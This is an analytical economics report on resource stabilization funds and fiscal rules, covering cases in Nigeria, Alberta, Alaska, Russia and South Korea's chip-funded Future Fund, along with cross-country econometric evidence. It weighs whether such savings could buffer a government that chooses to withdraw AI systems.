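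Nigeria had another windfall in 2026, when war between the United States and Iran disrupted supplies and oil rose above $115 a barrel in April. Daily Trust's *Nigeria* (2026) estimates that the country earned about 5 trillion naira more than expected in roughly six months, equal to nearly 9 percent of that year's federal budget. The newspaper had to make its own estimate because there is no public record of the amount, and citizens cannot demand that the government save a windfall whose size they don't know.

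The three levels of government still divide their common revenue every month. In November they shared 2.441 trillion naira (Obiechina, 2026, *FG, States, LGs Share N2.441trn October 2026 Revenue*). Without a working buffer, states and local councils have to absorb swings in revenue themselves. Obienyi (2026), in *FAAC allocations face fresh volatility as oil, tax revenues fluctuate*, expects the payments they receive to remain unstable.

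### Alberta stops its deposits

Alberta, Canada's main oil province, stopped adding to its Heritage Fund but never emptied it. From 1976 the province deposited 30 percent of its oil and gas revenue. In the early 1980s it halved that share and began to spend the fund's investment income. After the oil price collapsed in 1986, the government faced large deficits, and in 1987 it ended regular deposits.

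Stopping deposits in a slump makes sense, since Alberta would have had to borrow the money. But it may have been a mistake not to restart regular deposits when prices recovered. Later governments made a few deposits in good years, but they preferred to keep taxes low, pay off debt and increase spending. By the mid-2000s Alberta had eliminated the debt it had run up after 1986, and in 2006 it sent every resident a check for C$400. Ossowski records that the province suspended its balanced-budget rule from 2010. It borrowed heavily again after the next oil crash, in 2014.

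The fund held nearly C$13 billion in 1987 and about C$30 billion in 2025. Canadian consumer prices rose by a factor of about 2.4 over those years, so the fund was worth about as much in real terms as when the deposits stopped, despite almost four more decades of oil production. The provincial government now wants it to reach C$250 billion by 2050, mainly by leaving the investment income in the fund. No outside body can hold a future government to that plan, and the next deficit will again tempt the government to spend the income.

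### Alaska's dividend

Alaska protected its savings better than Alberta did. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to require that at least a quarter of certain oil revenues, chiefly royalties, go into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal but may not spend it, and only another amendment approved by voters could change that. But the legislature can spend the fund's investment earnings by an ordinary majority.

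Since 1982 the state has used part of those earnings to pay a yearly dividend to nearly every resident. The dividend gives people a personal reason to object if politicians waste the fund, which probably helps explain why the principal is intact. But Ossowski notes that residents also came to regard the payment as an entitlement. At times Alaska paid dividends and made deposits while borrowing elsewhere, much as Ghana did with its oil funds.

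The conflict became public after oil prices fell in 2014. Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax, so oil revenue had been paying for most public services. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which cut the payment from roughly $2,000 to $1,022. The state supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the legislature must approve the dividend each year, like any other spending. A 2018 law allowed the state to take about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year for both dividends and services, but set no rule for dividing the money between them.

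Legislators have argued over the division ever since. In 2025 they set the dividend at $1,000. The old formula, which they have never repealed, would have paid well over $3,000. A larger dividend leaves less money for schools, the police or other services, unless the state raises taxes or takes more from the fund.

The Permanent Fund held more than $80 billion in 2025, so it has clearly worked as a way to save. It is less useful as a buffer than its size suggests, because the state can use only the earnings and has already committed most of them to ordinary spending and dividends. A public fund that paid dividends from AI shares would probably have the same problem. In an emergency withdrawal of AI, the government would want to keep the fund's income for public services at the same time as households were counting on their dividend checks.

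### Russia's reserves in slumps and in war

Russia is the one country here that built a large buffer, used it, and built another. In 2008 it divided its stabilization fund into a Reserve Fund to cover deficits and a National Wealth Fund originally meant to support pensions. The Reserve Fund held about $137 billion at the start of 2009. The financial crisis had cut the price of oil, and the government spent more than half of the fund that year and most of the rest in 2010. The government could then rely on oil revenue again because the price had recovered.

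The second slump lasted longer. Oil lost half its value in 2014, and Western sanctions over the annexation of Crimea made it hard for Russia to borrow abroad. By May 2015 the Reserve Fund was down to about 6 percent of GDP, enough to cover the expected deficit for less than two years, according to an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2015). The fund lasted until the end of 2017, partly because the government cut spending. Russia then merged its remaining reserves into the National Wealth Fund and adopted a strict rule that required the government to save all oil revenue above about $40 a barrel.

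Under that rule the government rebuilt its savings quickly. By February 1, 2022, the liquid part of the fund, the money and gold the state can use at short notice, was worth 8.78 trillion roubles, according to IntelliNews' *Russia's finance ministry to tighten budget rule as oil revenues sink*. Later that month Russia invaded Ukraine. Over the next year it lost most of its gas sales to Europe, and the European Union stopped nearly all purchases of seaborne Russian oil.

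The government has since spent much of the liquid part of the fund:

| Date | Liquid part of the fund (trillion roubles) |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | 8.78 |
| June 2025 | 2.8 |
| Early 2026 | 4.23 |
| November 2026 | 3.6 |

There is a good case that the savings did what the government wanted. *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Russia spent about 16 trillion roubles, or 7.5 percent of GDP, on its military in 2025 and still had a deficit of only 2.6 percent. *Russia's National Welfare Fund at Risk of Depletion By 2026, Economists Warn* (The Moscow Times, 2025) described a forecast by Russian economists that the fund could run out by 2026, but it has not. On December 1, 2026, Finance Minister Anton Siluanov said that reserves from earlier years had softened the effect of sanctions (quoted in Николаев, 2026, *Силуанов рассказал, в чем помогает увеличение ФНБ*). He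 was defending his own policy, but the claim is plausible.

The fund was not the largest source of money, though. Re: Russia estimates that the government used just over $70 billion of the fund's liquid assets between 2022 and 2025. It also had about $170 billion from the very high oil prices of 2022, and $150 billion from past company profits and a special dividend from Gazprom, the state gas company. The fund therefore supplied less than a fifth of the combined total. The spending also raised inflation, so Russians paid for part of the war through higher prices.

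Russia's National Wealth Fund was still worth 13.06 trillion roubles on November 1, 2026, or 5.6 percent of GDP, according to finance ministry data in Кашеварова's *Объем Фонда национального благосостояния России превысил 13 трлн рублей* (2026). But only 3.6 trillion of that was liquid, mostly in Chinese yuan and gold. The rest is in assets such as bank shares and loans for domestic projects, which the state could not sell quickly without a large loss. BOFIT's *Russia's rising military spending has crowded out other expenditure* (2026) reports that the ministry expects a deficit of 7.3 trillion roubles in 2026, and the liquid part of the fund would cover about half of it.

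Russia's rule also came under strain in 2026. It sets a cut-off price, currently $59 a barrel. The government saves the revenue earned above that price, and when oil is cheaper it sells yuan or gold from the fund to cover the shortfall. Russian oil averaged about $40 in December 2025 and January 2026, so the government was drawing about 200 billion roubles a month. In *Russia*, a consultant's note, Gavrilenkov (2026) warned that the liquid part of the fund could be gone by the end of 2027.

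Siluanov's answer was to lower the cut-off price, as Interfax's *Russia preparing to tighten fiscal rule again* (2026) reported in February. With oil at $40 and a cut-off of $59, the fund has to cover $19 a barrel. Lowering the cut-off to $50 would reduce that to $10, and the government would have to find the other $9 through spending cuts, taxes or borrowing. Officials were considering a 10 percent cut in spending outside defense and social programs.

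Then the Iran war pushed up the price of oil. In March sources told Reuters that the cut-off would stay where it was for the year and that the spending cuts were now uncertain, according to The Moscow Times (2026). The finance ministry had already suspended the rule's currency operations, and Interfax's *Fiscal rule could be changed from 2027* (2026) reports that any larger change would wait for the next three-year budget. A lower cut-off would have made the government save more of the windfall, and the government postponed the reform when saving would have been easiest. President Vladimir Putin said in December that the fund would gain about 1 trillion roubles in 2026 (Смоленцева, *ФНБ России прибавит около 1 трлн рублей по итогам 2026 года*, 2026), but its liquid part had shrunk by about 0.2 trillion in October alone.

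Russia since 2022 is the closest of these cases to an emergency withdrawal of AI, because the government's own decision led to the loss of revenue and savings helped it bear the cost. The parallel is loose. The war raised energy prices at first, so Russia earned more in 2022 and lost revenue only later, whereas a government that shut down AI systems would lose revenue at once. There is also no public evidence that the size of the fund affected the decision to invade. Western governments responded to the invasion by freezing about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, which shows that a government can lose access to part of its buffer because of the decision the buffer was meant to pay for. The case also shows that a buffer helps a government persist with a costly decision, whether or not the decision is a good one.

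### What the surviving funds have in common

The table compares these funds, and Norway's, by how hard it was for a government to get at the money.

| Fund | Main protection | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska, principal | State constitution | Intact; whole fund above $80 billion in 2025 |
| Norway | Political guideline with cross-party support | Roughly NOK 22,500 billion in 2026 |
| Alberta | Ordinary law | About C$30 billion in 2025, little changed since 1987 after inflation |
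| Russia, liquid part | Ordinary law | Down by more than half since early 2022 |
| Venezuela | Ordinary law | $3 million in 2018 |
| Chad, savings fund | Ordinary law and a loan agreement | Abolished |
| Nigeria, oil account | Bargaining between governments | About half a million dollars in 2025 |

Strong legal protection seems to have helped Alaska, but Norway's guideline has almost no legal protection. In both places, many people would notice and object if a government raided the fund. Nigerians, in contrast, have no official figure for their latest windfall.

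Venezuela had to make deposits in its fund even when it was running a deficit, so it borrowed to make them. Ossowski found that governments with such rigid rules often changed, suspended or ignored them. Funds that only smooth revenue within a single year, by comparing the actual oil price with the one in the budget, proved more durable. But they give a government an incentive to budget for a high price, since it can then withdraw money when the actual price is lower. Ossowski prefers Norway's arrangement, partly because the fund cannot spend money itself. Venezuela's Fonden could spend money directly, and it became a second budget.

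Norway, Alaska and Alberta also had wealthy taxpayers and independent courts to fall back on, while Chad was one of the poorest countries in the world and was fighting a rebellion. Chad's savings fund might have failed under any rule, and Norway might have saved its oil money even under a worse rule. Timor-Leste copied much of Norway's design but has for years withdrawn more than its own guideline recommends, so the design is not enough by itself.

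These cases are also a poor sample. Case studies tend to cover conspicuous failures, such as the funds of Venezuela, Chad and Nigeria, or conspicuous successes, such as Norway's, and rarely cover funds that worked moderately well in ordinary countries. A feature shared by all the surviving funds may therefore be just as common among unstudied funds, including some that failed. Seven funds are too few to separate the effect of a rule from the effects of wealth, peace and honest administration.

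## What comparisons across countries find

Economists have compared dozens of countries over several decades to see whether those with a fund or a rule manage their budgets better, since no one can observe how Alaska or Nigeria would have spent its oil money under different arrangements. Several economists find that public spending is typically 10 to 20 percent less erratic where a stabilization fund exists. They disagree about whether funds or rules keep spending from rising in booms and falling in slumps.

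According to the World Bank's *Fiscal Policy in Commodity Exporters* (2024), fiscal policy is about 30 percent more procyclical and about 40 percent more volatile in developing countries that export commodities than in other developing countries.

### Careful governments and their funds

Suppose ten oil exporters with funds have steadier budgets than ten without. The funds may have steadied the budgets, but cautious governments are also more likely to set up funds, and they would probably have spent cautiously without them. A simple comparison of the two groups would mix the effect of the funds with the effect of that caution. Economists call this selection bias, and it also affects comparisons of countries with and without fiscal rules.

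The bias can also make funds look worse than they are. Governments often create a fund after a slump, as Norway did after the oil price crash of 1986. If countries with the most volatile budgets are the most likely to create funds, countries with funds may have more volatile spending even if every fund reduces that volatility. This might explain an early result by Crain and Devlin, who found that resource funds were associated with more volatile budgets in 71 countries from 1970 to 2000, particularly in oil exporters.

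### Do funds make spending steadier?

Sugawara (2014), in *From Volatility to Stability in Expenditure*, compared 68 resource-rich countries between 1988 and 2012. Spending was 13 percent less volatile in countries with a stabilization fund, and other versions of the calculation gave similar results. If a government's spending growth typically strays 10 percentage points from its expected level, a 13 percent reduction would bring that to 8.7 points. Countries with fiscal rules or better political institutions also had steadier spending.

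Taguchi and Ganbayar (2022), in *An Econometric Study on the Classification and Effectiveness of Natural Resource Funds*, sorted 54 funds in 41 countries by purpose. They too found that governments with a stabilization fund had steadier spending. Those governments also had a steadier primary balance, which is the budget balance before interest payments.

In the IMF working paper *Do Sovereign Wealth Funds Reduce Fiscal Policy Pro-cyclicality?*, Al-Sadiq and Gutiérrez (2023) criticize earlier researchers for not dealing properly with selection bias. Their data cover 182 countries from 1980 to 2019. They estimated how fast each government's day-to-day spending would normally grow, given economic growth, inflation and income per person. They treated any spending growth the estimate could not explain as the government's own discretion, and measured how widely it varied.

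They then tried two ways of removing the bias. First, they estimated how likely each country was to create a stabilization fund, based on its growth, inflation, foreign reserves, export prices, democracy score and fiscal rules, and on the world oil price. They used these estimates to correct the comparison. Second, they used matching, which paired each country that had a fund with up to five countries that had seemed about as likely to create one but had not.

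The table converts their results into percentages.

| Method | Reduction in volatility, all countries | Reduction, commodity exporters |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for the likelihood of creating a fund | 46% | 54% |
| Matching with similar countries | 10–13% | about 17% |

Al-Sadiq and Gutiérrez's main estimate is about 14 percent, close to the matching results. But two methods designed to remove the same bias give estimates that differ by a factor of three or four. The larger estimates would make sense if turbulent countries are more likely to create funds, because the turbulence would hide some of the funds' benefit until the bias was corrected. The matching results are safer to rely on, because the larger estimates depend heavily on correctly describing why governments create funds, a weakness that Al-Sadiq and Gutiérrez acknowledge.

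Economists can match countries only on things they can measure. Two countries may have the same inflation rate and democracy score while one has a much stricter finance ministry. If that country is also the one with the fund, some of the 10 to 17 percent is due to the ministry. The data also record only whether a country has a stabilization fund and the fund's stated purpose. A fund with $3 million left, like Venezuela's, would count the same as a full one.

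### Steady spending can still follow the boom

Less volatile spending is not necessarily less procyclical. Suppose an economy grows by 4 percent one year, shrinks by 4 percent the next, and then repeats the pattern. One government changes its spending by the same percentages in the same years. Another raises spending by 4 percent in each of the first two years and cuts it by 4 percent in each of the last two. Their spending is equally volatile, but only the first government's is procyclical, because the second's changes are uncorrelated with economic growth.

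The usual measure of volatility widens this difference. Al-Sadiq and Gutiérrez subtract the part of spending growth that economic growth can explain, which removes most of the swings in the first government's spending. A fund could therefore score well on their measure even if spending still rose in every boom.

Koh (2017), in *Fiscal Policy in Oil-exporting Countries*, examined how procyclical government spending was and how volatile government consumption was in 42 oil exporters between 1960 and 2014, and found that the two did not move together. Koh used a panel vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on past values of itself and of all the others. The equations are estimated on many countries at once and used to trace how an unexpected change in one variable affects the rest. In countries with good institutions, oil funds made spending less procyclical.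 In countries with weak institutions, the evidence for this effect was poor, but government consumption was less volatile in those that had a fund.

One possible reading of Koh's results is that governments with weak institutions use a fund to avoid sudden cuts but still spend more whenever oil is expensive. Institutions may also affect which governments create a fund and whether they follow its rules, so dividing countries by the quality of their institutions does not remove selection bias.

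### World prices as an outside shock

Procyclicality is also hard to measure. Public spending tends to rise when the economy grows, but it also makes the economy grow, so the two would move together even if the government paid no attention to booms. To separate cause from effect, economists look for something that changes a country's growth but isn't caused by its government. For a country that exports one main commodity, the world price of that commodity is a good candidate. Kenya's budget, for example, has no noticeable influence on the world price of coffee.

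Coutinho, Georgiou and three co-authors applied this idea to data from 84 resource-dependent countries from 1962 to 2011. They used the previous year's change in the price of each country's main export to predict its economic growth, then measured how government consumption responded to that predicted growth alone. A 1 percent increase in GDP led to about 2.7 percent more government consumption, a very strong procyclical response.

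In *Limiting Fiscal Procyclicality*, Coutinho, Georgiou and colleagues (2013) tested whether spending was less procyclical in countries that had funds or rules. They concluded that sovereign wealth funds (a general term for state-owned investment funds) limited procyclical spending more successfully than fiscal rules did. In a 2021 version of the paper, they say only that funds can help in some instances, and they still find no evidence that rules do.

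The later version is more cautious because the method may not suit oil exporters. It assumes that a higher price affects public spending by making the whole economy grow. In Saudi Arabia, the state owns the oil company, so a higher price puts money directly into the treasury, and government spending may be what makes the economy grow. Coutinho and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without countries whose main export is oil, gas or coal. Spending was still procyclical, but the response fell from 2.7 to 1.5 percent, and the benefit of a fund was no longer statistically detectable.

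This is limited evidence against funds. Most of the remaining countries export farm products, but the researchers counted only funds that manage money from oil, gas, minerals and metals. Coffee and cocoa exporters presumably have few such funds, so there is little data for estimating the funds' effect.

A more basic limitation of both versions is selection bias. World prices help show that booms cause governments to spend more, because governments do not control those prices. But governments choose whether to create a fund, and those that do may differ from the rest in other ways that affect spending. Coutinho and colleagues also gave each country a single average score for the whole period, so a country that had a fund for 10 years out of 50 would score 0.2 throughout. They were therefore comparing different countries, not the same country before and after it created a fund.

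Coutinho and colleagues found better evidence that political institutions matter. Democracies responded less to booms, whether or not the sample included fuel exporters. To reduce the risk that causation ran in reverse, they predicted a country's institutions from features such as its religious divisions and whether it has a coast. These features are too old for recent budgets to have caused them, but they may affect budgets in ways unrelated to democracy.

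### Do fiscal rules restrain spending?

Bova, Medas and Poghosyan (2016) studied 48 exporters of oil, gas and minerals from 1970 to 2014 in *Macroeconomic Stability in Resource-Rich Countries*. They found that spending was procyclical and saw no sign that it had become less so in recent years. Adopting a fiscal rule made no significant difference to this pattern, but better political institutions did. According to Koh, they also found no clear benefit from resource funds.

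Frankel and others, cited by Koh, are more optimistic about the trend. They found that about a third of developing countries stopped running procyclical fiscal policies between 2000 and 2009. Around half of these countries were oil exporters, and many oil funds date from the same period. But oil prices rose for most of that decade, and a government can look disciplined as long as its revenue grows faster than it can spend.

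The best case for rules comes from Apeti, Basdevant and Salins (2023), in *Do Fiscal Rules Foster Fiscal Discipline in Resource-Rich Countries?*, another IMF working paper. They followed 57 countries, 28 of them oil exporters, from 1976 to 2021. They used the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports, instead of GDP growth. When the terms of trade improved by 10 percent, public spending grew about 1.1 percentage points faster the next year.

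Among oil exporters, the same improvement raised spending growth by about 1.8 points without a fiscal rule and by only 0.2 points with one. The difference is large, but the estimate is imprecise and passes only the loosest of the usual tests of statistical significance. Across all 57 countries, the effect of rules on spending growth was too small to distinguish from zero.

Rules had a clearer effect on the non-resource primary balance, which excludes resource revenue and interest payments. This balance normally worsened after export prices rose, because governments spent more. Rules offset about nine-tenths of the deterioration, and the effect appeared both in the whole sample and among oil exporters. Debt limits and balanced-budget rules had the most consistent effects. Too few countries had limits on spending or revenue to draw firm conclusions about them.

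Apeti and colleagues checked for selection bias by looking at the five years before each country adopted a rule. If careful governments were the ones adopting rules, their spending should already have been different in those years, but it wasn't. This is reassuring, though the check would miss a new government that comes in determined to save and adopts a rule in its first budget. Apeti and colleagues also cite a review by Heinemann and others, which covered many earlier studies of fiscal rules and found that the apparent benefit was much weaker when researchers tried to separate cause from correlation.

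None of these economists could measure well whether governments obeyed their rules. Records are better in the European Union, where some governments often broke the EU's fiscal rules. According to figures that Coutinho and colleagues cite, five member states always complied between 1999 and 2009, while Slovenia broke the rules 17 percent of the time, Poland 83 percent of the time, and Hungary all of the time.

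If many governments ignore their rules, the average effect of having a rule will be smaller than the effect of obeying one. But comparing only the governments that obeyed would bring back selection bias, since they are likely to be the careful ones. Apeti and colleagues instead used case studies of Botswana, Mongolia and Timor-Leste, and concluded that even a partly followed rule produces some discipline. They also found that frequent revisions and weak limits can make a rule much less effective.

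### The evidence from 2026

The newest large comparison is less favorable to both fiscal rules and stabilization funds. The World Bank's *Navigating Volatility* (2026) tracks 88 commodity-exporting developing countries for five years after a change in commodity prices. When prices rose by 1 percent, government revenue rose by about 0.3 percent that year and was 0.4 percent higher after five years. Governments saved much of the windfall at first, raising spending only slightly, but they gradually spent it, and by the end of the five years spending had caught up with revenue.

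Funds, rules and independent fiscal councils have become more common since 2000, but the World Bank finds that they have not reduced spending increases after large price shocks. It does think they partly explain why some exporters built up reserves over longer booms. In the typical energy exporter, the primary balance improved by about 0.9 percent of GDP a year in booms and worsened by about 1.1 percent a year in slumps, roughly as it should when a government uses a buffer.

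The delay matters for judging the other studies. An economist who looks only one year ahead, as Apeti and colleagues did with spending, could see restraint even if the windfall is gone five years later.

In *Natural Resource Funds and Their Stabilization Function*, Dymitrowska (2026) reviewed 21 works on whether resource funds stabilize economies. Sixteen concluded that they do, at least under certain conditions, and five that they don't. Seven of the eight statistical studies were among the sixteen. Such a tally is weak evidence, partly because it gives a study of one country the same weight as a study of 68. The review also leaves out several of the comparisons described here, including the unfavorable one by Bova and colleagues and the favorable one by Al-Sadiq and Gutiérrez.

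### Why the answers differ

| Study | Countries and years | Outcome | Effect of funds | Effect of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugawara | 68, 1988–2012 | Volatility | 13% lower | Lower |
| Al-Sadiq and Gutiérrez | 182, 1980–2019 | Volatility | 10–13% lower with matching | Not the focus |
| Koh | 42 oil exporters, 1960–2014 | Both | Depends on institutions | Not the focus |
| Bova and colleagues | 48, 1970–2014 | Procyclicality | None clear | None clear |
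| Coutinho and colleagues | 84, 1962–2011 | Procyclicality | Lower, but not without fuel exporters | None clear |
| Apeti and colleagues | 57, 1976–2021 | Procyclicality | Not the focus | Lower in oil exporters |
| World Bank | 88 developing countries | Spending after price shocks | None clear | None clear |

Much of the disagreement arises because economists measured different outcomes. Those who measured volatility mostly found that funds help, while those who measured procyclicality got mixed results. The more favorable results on procyclicality came from oil exporters or from countries with good institutions. This pattern is plausible, because it is easier to use savings to avoid a sudden cut than to refuse to spend during a boom.

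Results also depend on which countries a study includes. In 2019, commodities supplied 55 percent of government revenue in the average oil exporter that Apeti and colleagues examined, but only 11 percent in the average mining exporter, so a rule or fund has much more volatility to remove in oil exporters. A fund should also matter less in a country that can borrow easily, since its government can keep spending steady without savings. Averages over 182 countries combine countries where a fund might be essential with others that hardly need one.

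Other studies offer similar but inconclusive evidence. *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Macroeconomic Stabilization in the Home Economy* (2018) reports that funds are robustly associated with less procyclical budgets, and that rules are too, but less robustly. Mohaddes and Raissi (2017), in *Do Sovereign Wealth Funds Dampen the Negative Effects of Commodity Price Volatility?*, found that volatile export prices did less harm to economic growth in countries that had both a fund and better institutions. Since funds and better institutions tend to occur together, it is hard to tell how much the funds contributed by themselves.

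Judging from these comparisons, a stabilization fund probably makes government spending modestly steadier, and good political institutions probably matter at least as much as a fund or a fiscal rule.

### A loss the government chooses

None of these economists studied a revenue source that a government deliberately shut down. Dymitrowska notes that the studies she examined in depth all treated funds as buffers against commodity price shocks. The estimates therefore describe how budgets respond to rising and falling prices, which is much closer to a glut of AI chips than to an emergency withdrawal of AI.

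Cross-country data tend to omit the cases closest to a sudden stop in revenue. Dymitrowska's list of resource-rich countries for future research leaves out Syria, where civil war disrupted exports and official statistics broke down, and Sudan and South Sudan, partly because reliable figures do not exist. These exclusions make sense for a study of ordinary price swings, but they remove the countries that lost the most revenue in the shortest time.

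Even with better data, a deliberate shutdown would be harder to study than a price shock. World prices are useful to researchers because no single government sets them, but a government that closes an industry chooses the date, and its savings may influence that choice. If countries with large funds coped better with shutdowns, it might be because only countries that expected to cope had ordered one.

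*Treasure Troves* (Ahmadov, Althuis and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest public dataset on sovereign wealth funds so far, covering 145 funds in 79 countries between 1932 and 2023. It should allow better tests of how a fund's design affects ordinary budgets. But more data on funds will not show whether savings make a government more willing to give up revenue. For that, researchers would need to study a number of governments that had faced such a decision, including some that decided against it.

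## Tax revenue from the AI boom in South Korea, California and Ireland

South Korea expects to collect 584.4 trillion won in national taxes in 2027, about 41 percent more than it had budgeted for 2026, according to *‘관리재정수지’ 적자 줄었지만… 2028년부터 다시 악화* (이, 2026). The main reason is that AI has increased worldwide demand for chips, which has raised Korean chipmakers' profits. California and Ireland benefit from AI less directly. California taxes the gains and stock-based pay of people who own technology shares, and Ireland taxes the profits of a few multinational companies. All three governments save some of the money, but they differ in how much they save and how easily they can spend those savings.

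### South Korea's Future Fund

On December 2, 2026, South Korea's National Assembly passed a budget of 825 trillion won ($621 billion) for 2027 after a last-minute deal between the two main parties, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The assembly also created the Future Fund, which will receive part of the tax revenue from the chip boom. The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026) puts the fund's expected starting size at 201.5 trillion won, nearly a quarter as much as the budget. The government had proposed 162.3 trillion won in September, and the other 39.2 trillion comes from higher-than-expected tax revenue in 2026.

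The government will save only part of this. The table uses figures from 임 (2026), *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, and from the September proposal.

| Use of the fund in 2027 (trillion won) | September proposal | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| Reserve | 104.4 | 129.2 |
| Everything else, such as reducing new borrowing | 12.5 | 33.3 |
| Total | 162.3 | 201.5 |

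The project money is divided among four accounts. The largest, with 13.7 trillion won, is for new sources of economic growth, including AI. Regional development gets 9.8 trillion, education and talent 9.0 trillion, and young people 6.4 trillion.

Project spending is lower in the final version mainly because lawmakers moved 11 programs worth 6.9 trillion won to the ordinary budget and other public funds. The programs include a child allowance and grants for people who marry or have a child. The state will still pay for them, so the change saved little money.

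The revenue depends heavily on Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. The government expects the two companies to pay more than 100 trillion won in taxes in 2026, according to BizHanKook's *‘Surplus Tax Revenue’ or ‘Additional Tax Revenue’?*. That is equivalent to over a fifth of the 478.6 trillion won in national taxes that officials now expect for the year.

### How the benchmark works

The government explained in August how it would decide how much to save. It compares the tax revenue it expects next year with a benchmark based on average annual growth over the past ten years (Jun, 2026, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*). Expected revenue above the benchmark goes into the fund. If revenue later falls below the benchmark, the government can move money from the fund to the general budget. The benchmark covers internal taxes, which exclude customs duties.

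This resembles the reference-level rule, except that the reference level rises every year. Suppose a state collects 100 in taxes and its revenue has grown by 5 percent a year for a decade, so the benchmark for the next year is 105. If a chip boom is expected to raise revenue to 140, the state puts 35 into the fund and keeps 105 for its ordinary budget.

The boom then becomes part of the ten-year average. After one year of 40 percent growth and nine years of 5 percent growth, the average is 8.5 percent, so the benchmark rises faster than before. The table continues the example with two more years of high revenue and then a slump, comparing a benchmark that always grows by 5 percent with one that the government recalculates every year. Both start from the previous year's benchmark, and the example ignores interest.

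| Year | Revenue | Benchmark growing by 5% | Paid into fund | Recalculated benchmark | Paid into fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 105 | 35 | 105 | 35 |
| 2 | 140 | 110 | 30 | 114 | 26 |
| 3 | 140 | 116 | 24 | 123 | 17 |
| 4 | 115 | 122 | −7 | 132 | −17 |
| Left in fund | | | 82 | | 61 |

With the recalculated benchmark, the state saves less during the boom and withdraws more than twice as much in the slump. The effect would be much stronger if officials applied the average growth rate to the previous year's actual revenue. The benchmark for year 2 would then be 152, and the state would have to withdraw money in the middle of the boom.

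A rising benchmark makes sense if the chip industry has become permanently larger, because a fixed one would force the state to save money it could safely spend. But the formula raises the benchmark whether or not the boom will last. Chile's experts raised their reference price while copper was expensive, and a mechanical average has the same weakness even when nobody is optimistic.

The formula also relies on the government's forecast of next year's taxes, and recent forecasts have been poor. Revenue fell short of the budget by 56.4 trillion won in 2023 and 30.8 trillion in 2024, according to 김 (2026), in *200조 넘보는 미래기금…‘쌓는 법’은 있는데 ‘쓰는 곳’은*. For 2026, officials now expect 63.2 trillion more than they budgeted. If the state in the example expected 140 but collected only 120, it would have promised the fund 35 when revenue was only 15 above the benchmark. It would have to take back the other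 20 or borrow it.

The ten-year benchmark and the return of money in bad years both come from the August plan. The September budget still measured the windfall against a ten-year trend. Press reports on the final law describe a tighter limit on the government's discretion and a new power to redeem government bonds, but they mention no change to the benchmark or the withdrawals. The August plan allowed the government to return money to the budget but did not require it. If the law also leaves withdrawals to the government's judgment, ministers could keep the money for projects during a slump.

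### The dispute over what counts as a windfall

Korean budget law already used the term excess revenue for tax the state collects above its forecast. The government normally needs the Assembly to pass a supplementary budget before it can spend this money. For the Future Fund, the ministry introduced another category for the amount by which forecast revenue exceeds the long-term trend. It calls this additional revenue in Korean and "windfall revenue" in English.

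If the trend is 105, the forecast is 140 and the state collects 150, the windfall revenue is 35 and the excess revenue is 10. The government can include the 35 in its plans before the year begins and use it without a supplementary budget, but the 10 appears only later. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026) reports that the government may use excess revenue for a supplementary budget, debt repayment or the fund.

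The distinction makes economic sense because even an accurately forecast boom can be temporary. A state that saved only the revenue above its forecast would save nothing from a boom it had predicted correctly.

Critics objected to the powers the new category gave the government. *미래대응기금 두고 여야 충돌…“재정 안정화 저수지” vs “편법 저수지”* (신, 2026) reports that both parties compared the fund to a reservoir. The ruling Democratic Party said it was for fiscal stability, while the opposition People Power Party called it a trick that would let the government manage money outside the Assembly's control.

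The opposition had some grounds for this. The government wanted the power to change each main spending item by up to 30 percent without returning to the Assembly, while the limit for ordinary project funds is 20 percent. Financial News' *Criticism of the Future Response Fund as a "slush fund"* (2026) reports the government's reply that the fund would build medium- and long-term fiscal capacity. The December deal reduced the limit to 20 percent, which would still let ministers move 1 trillion won on a 5 trillion won item without a vote.

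The definition also affected local governments, which by law receive 19.24 percent of internal tax revenue. The August plan excluded money set aside for the fund from that calculation. If the state collected 100 and put 30 into the fund, local governments would receive about 13.5 instead of 19.2. The government also planned to end a separate rule that had given local education offices a fixed share of internal taxes since 1972. It now wants to link their grants to economic growth and the number of school-age children, without letting the total fall.

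There is a good argument for the education reform, because the school-age population has shrunk by about a third since 2010 while tax revenue has grown. A chip boom also no longer increases school budgets automatically, which should make education spending steadier. But money that local bodies used to receive by formula now passes through a fund that the central government manages. Nigeria's governors fought a similar plan for years. South Korea's central government has much more legal authority over its taxes than Nigeria's does, so its fund is less exposed to that kind of dispute.

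### Saving 104 trillion won while borrowing 100 trillion

The sharpest criticism came from economists who think South Korea should repay debt first. Under the September plan, the fund would keep 104.4 trillion won in reserve while the general budget borrowed about 100 trillion won from another public fund, which would raise the money by selling government bonds. Fifty-two members of Korean economics and public finance associations issued a statement against the plan on November 26. Kim Woo-cheol, the president of the Korean Association of Public Finance, compared it to borrowing 100 trillion won to build a reservoir worth 100 trillion won.

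The economists calculated that the state would lose more than 200 billion won a year, because the government paid 4.07 percent on new bonds in October but expected the reserve to earn 3.85 percent (여 (2026), *빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈…162조 미래기금의 숙제*, reports both sides). Ryu Deok-hyun, a presidential adviser on public finance, replied that the money would not disappear, because the state would own it as a financial asset. He accused the critics of counting the debt but not the assets.

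Ryu is right about the accounting, and the annual cost is small. A gap of 0.22 percentage points on 104.4 trillion won comes to about 230 billion won, or roughly 0.03 percent of the budget. The gap is far smaller than Ghana's was, so South Korea would pay fairly little to have cash available when it might be hard to borrow.

The National Assembly Budget Office, which analyzes the budget for parliament, estimated that using 30 trillion won of the reserve to reduce borrowing would save about 1.23 trillion won of interest a year (여, 2026, *미래기금 103조 쌓고 국채로 100조 빌린다…예정처 "재정운용 비효율"*). This figure overstates the cost of keeping the reserve, because the state would also lose the return on the 30 trillion won. At 3.8 percent, that return would be 1.14 trillion won a year, so the net saving would be only about 90 billion won.

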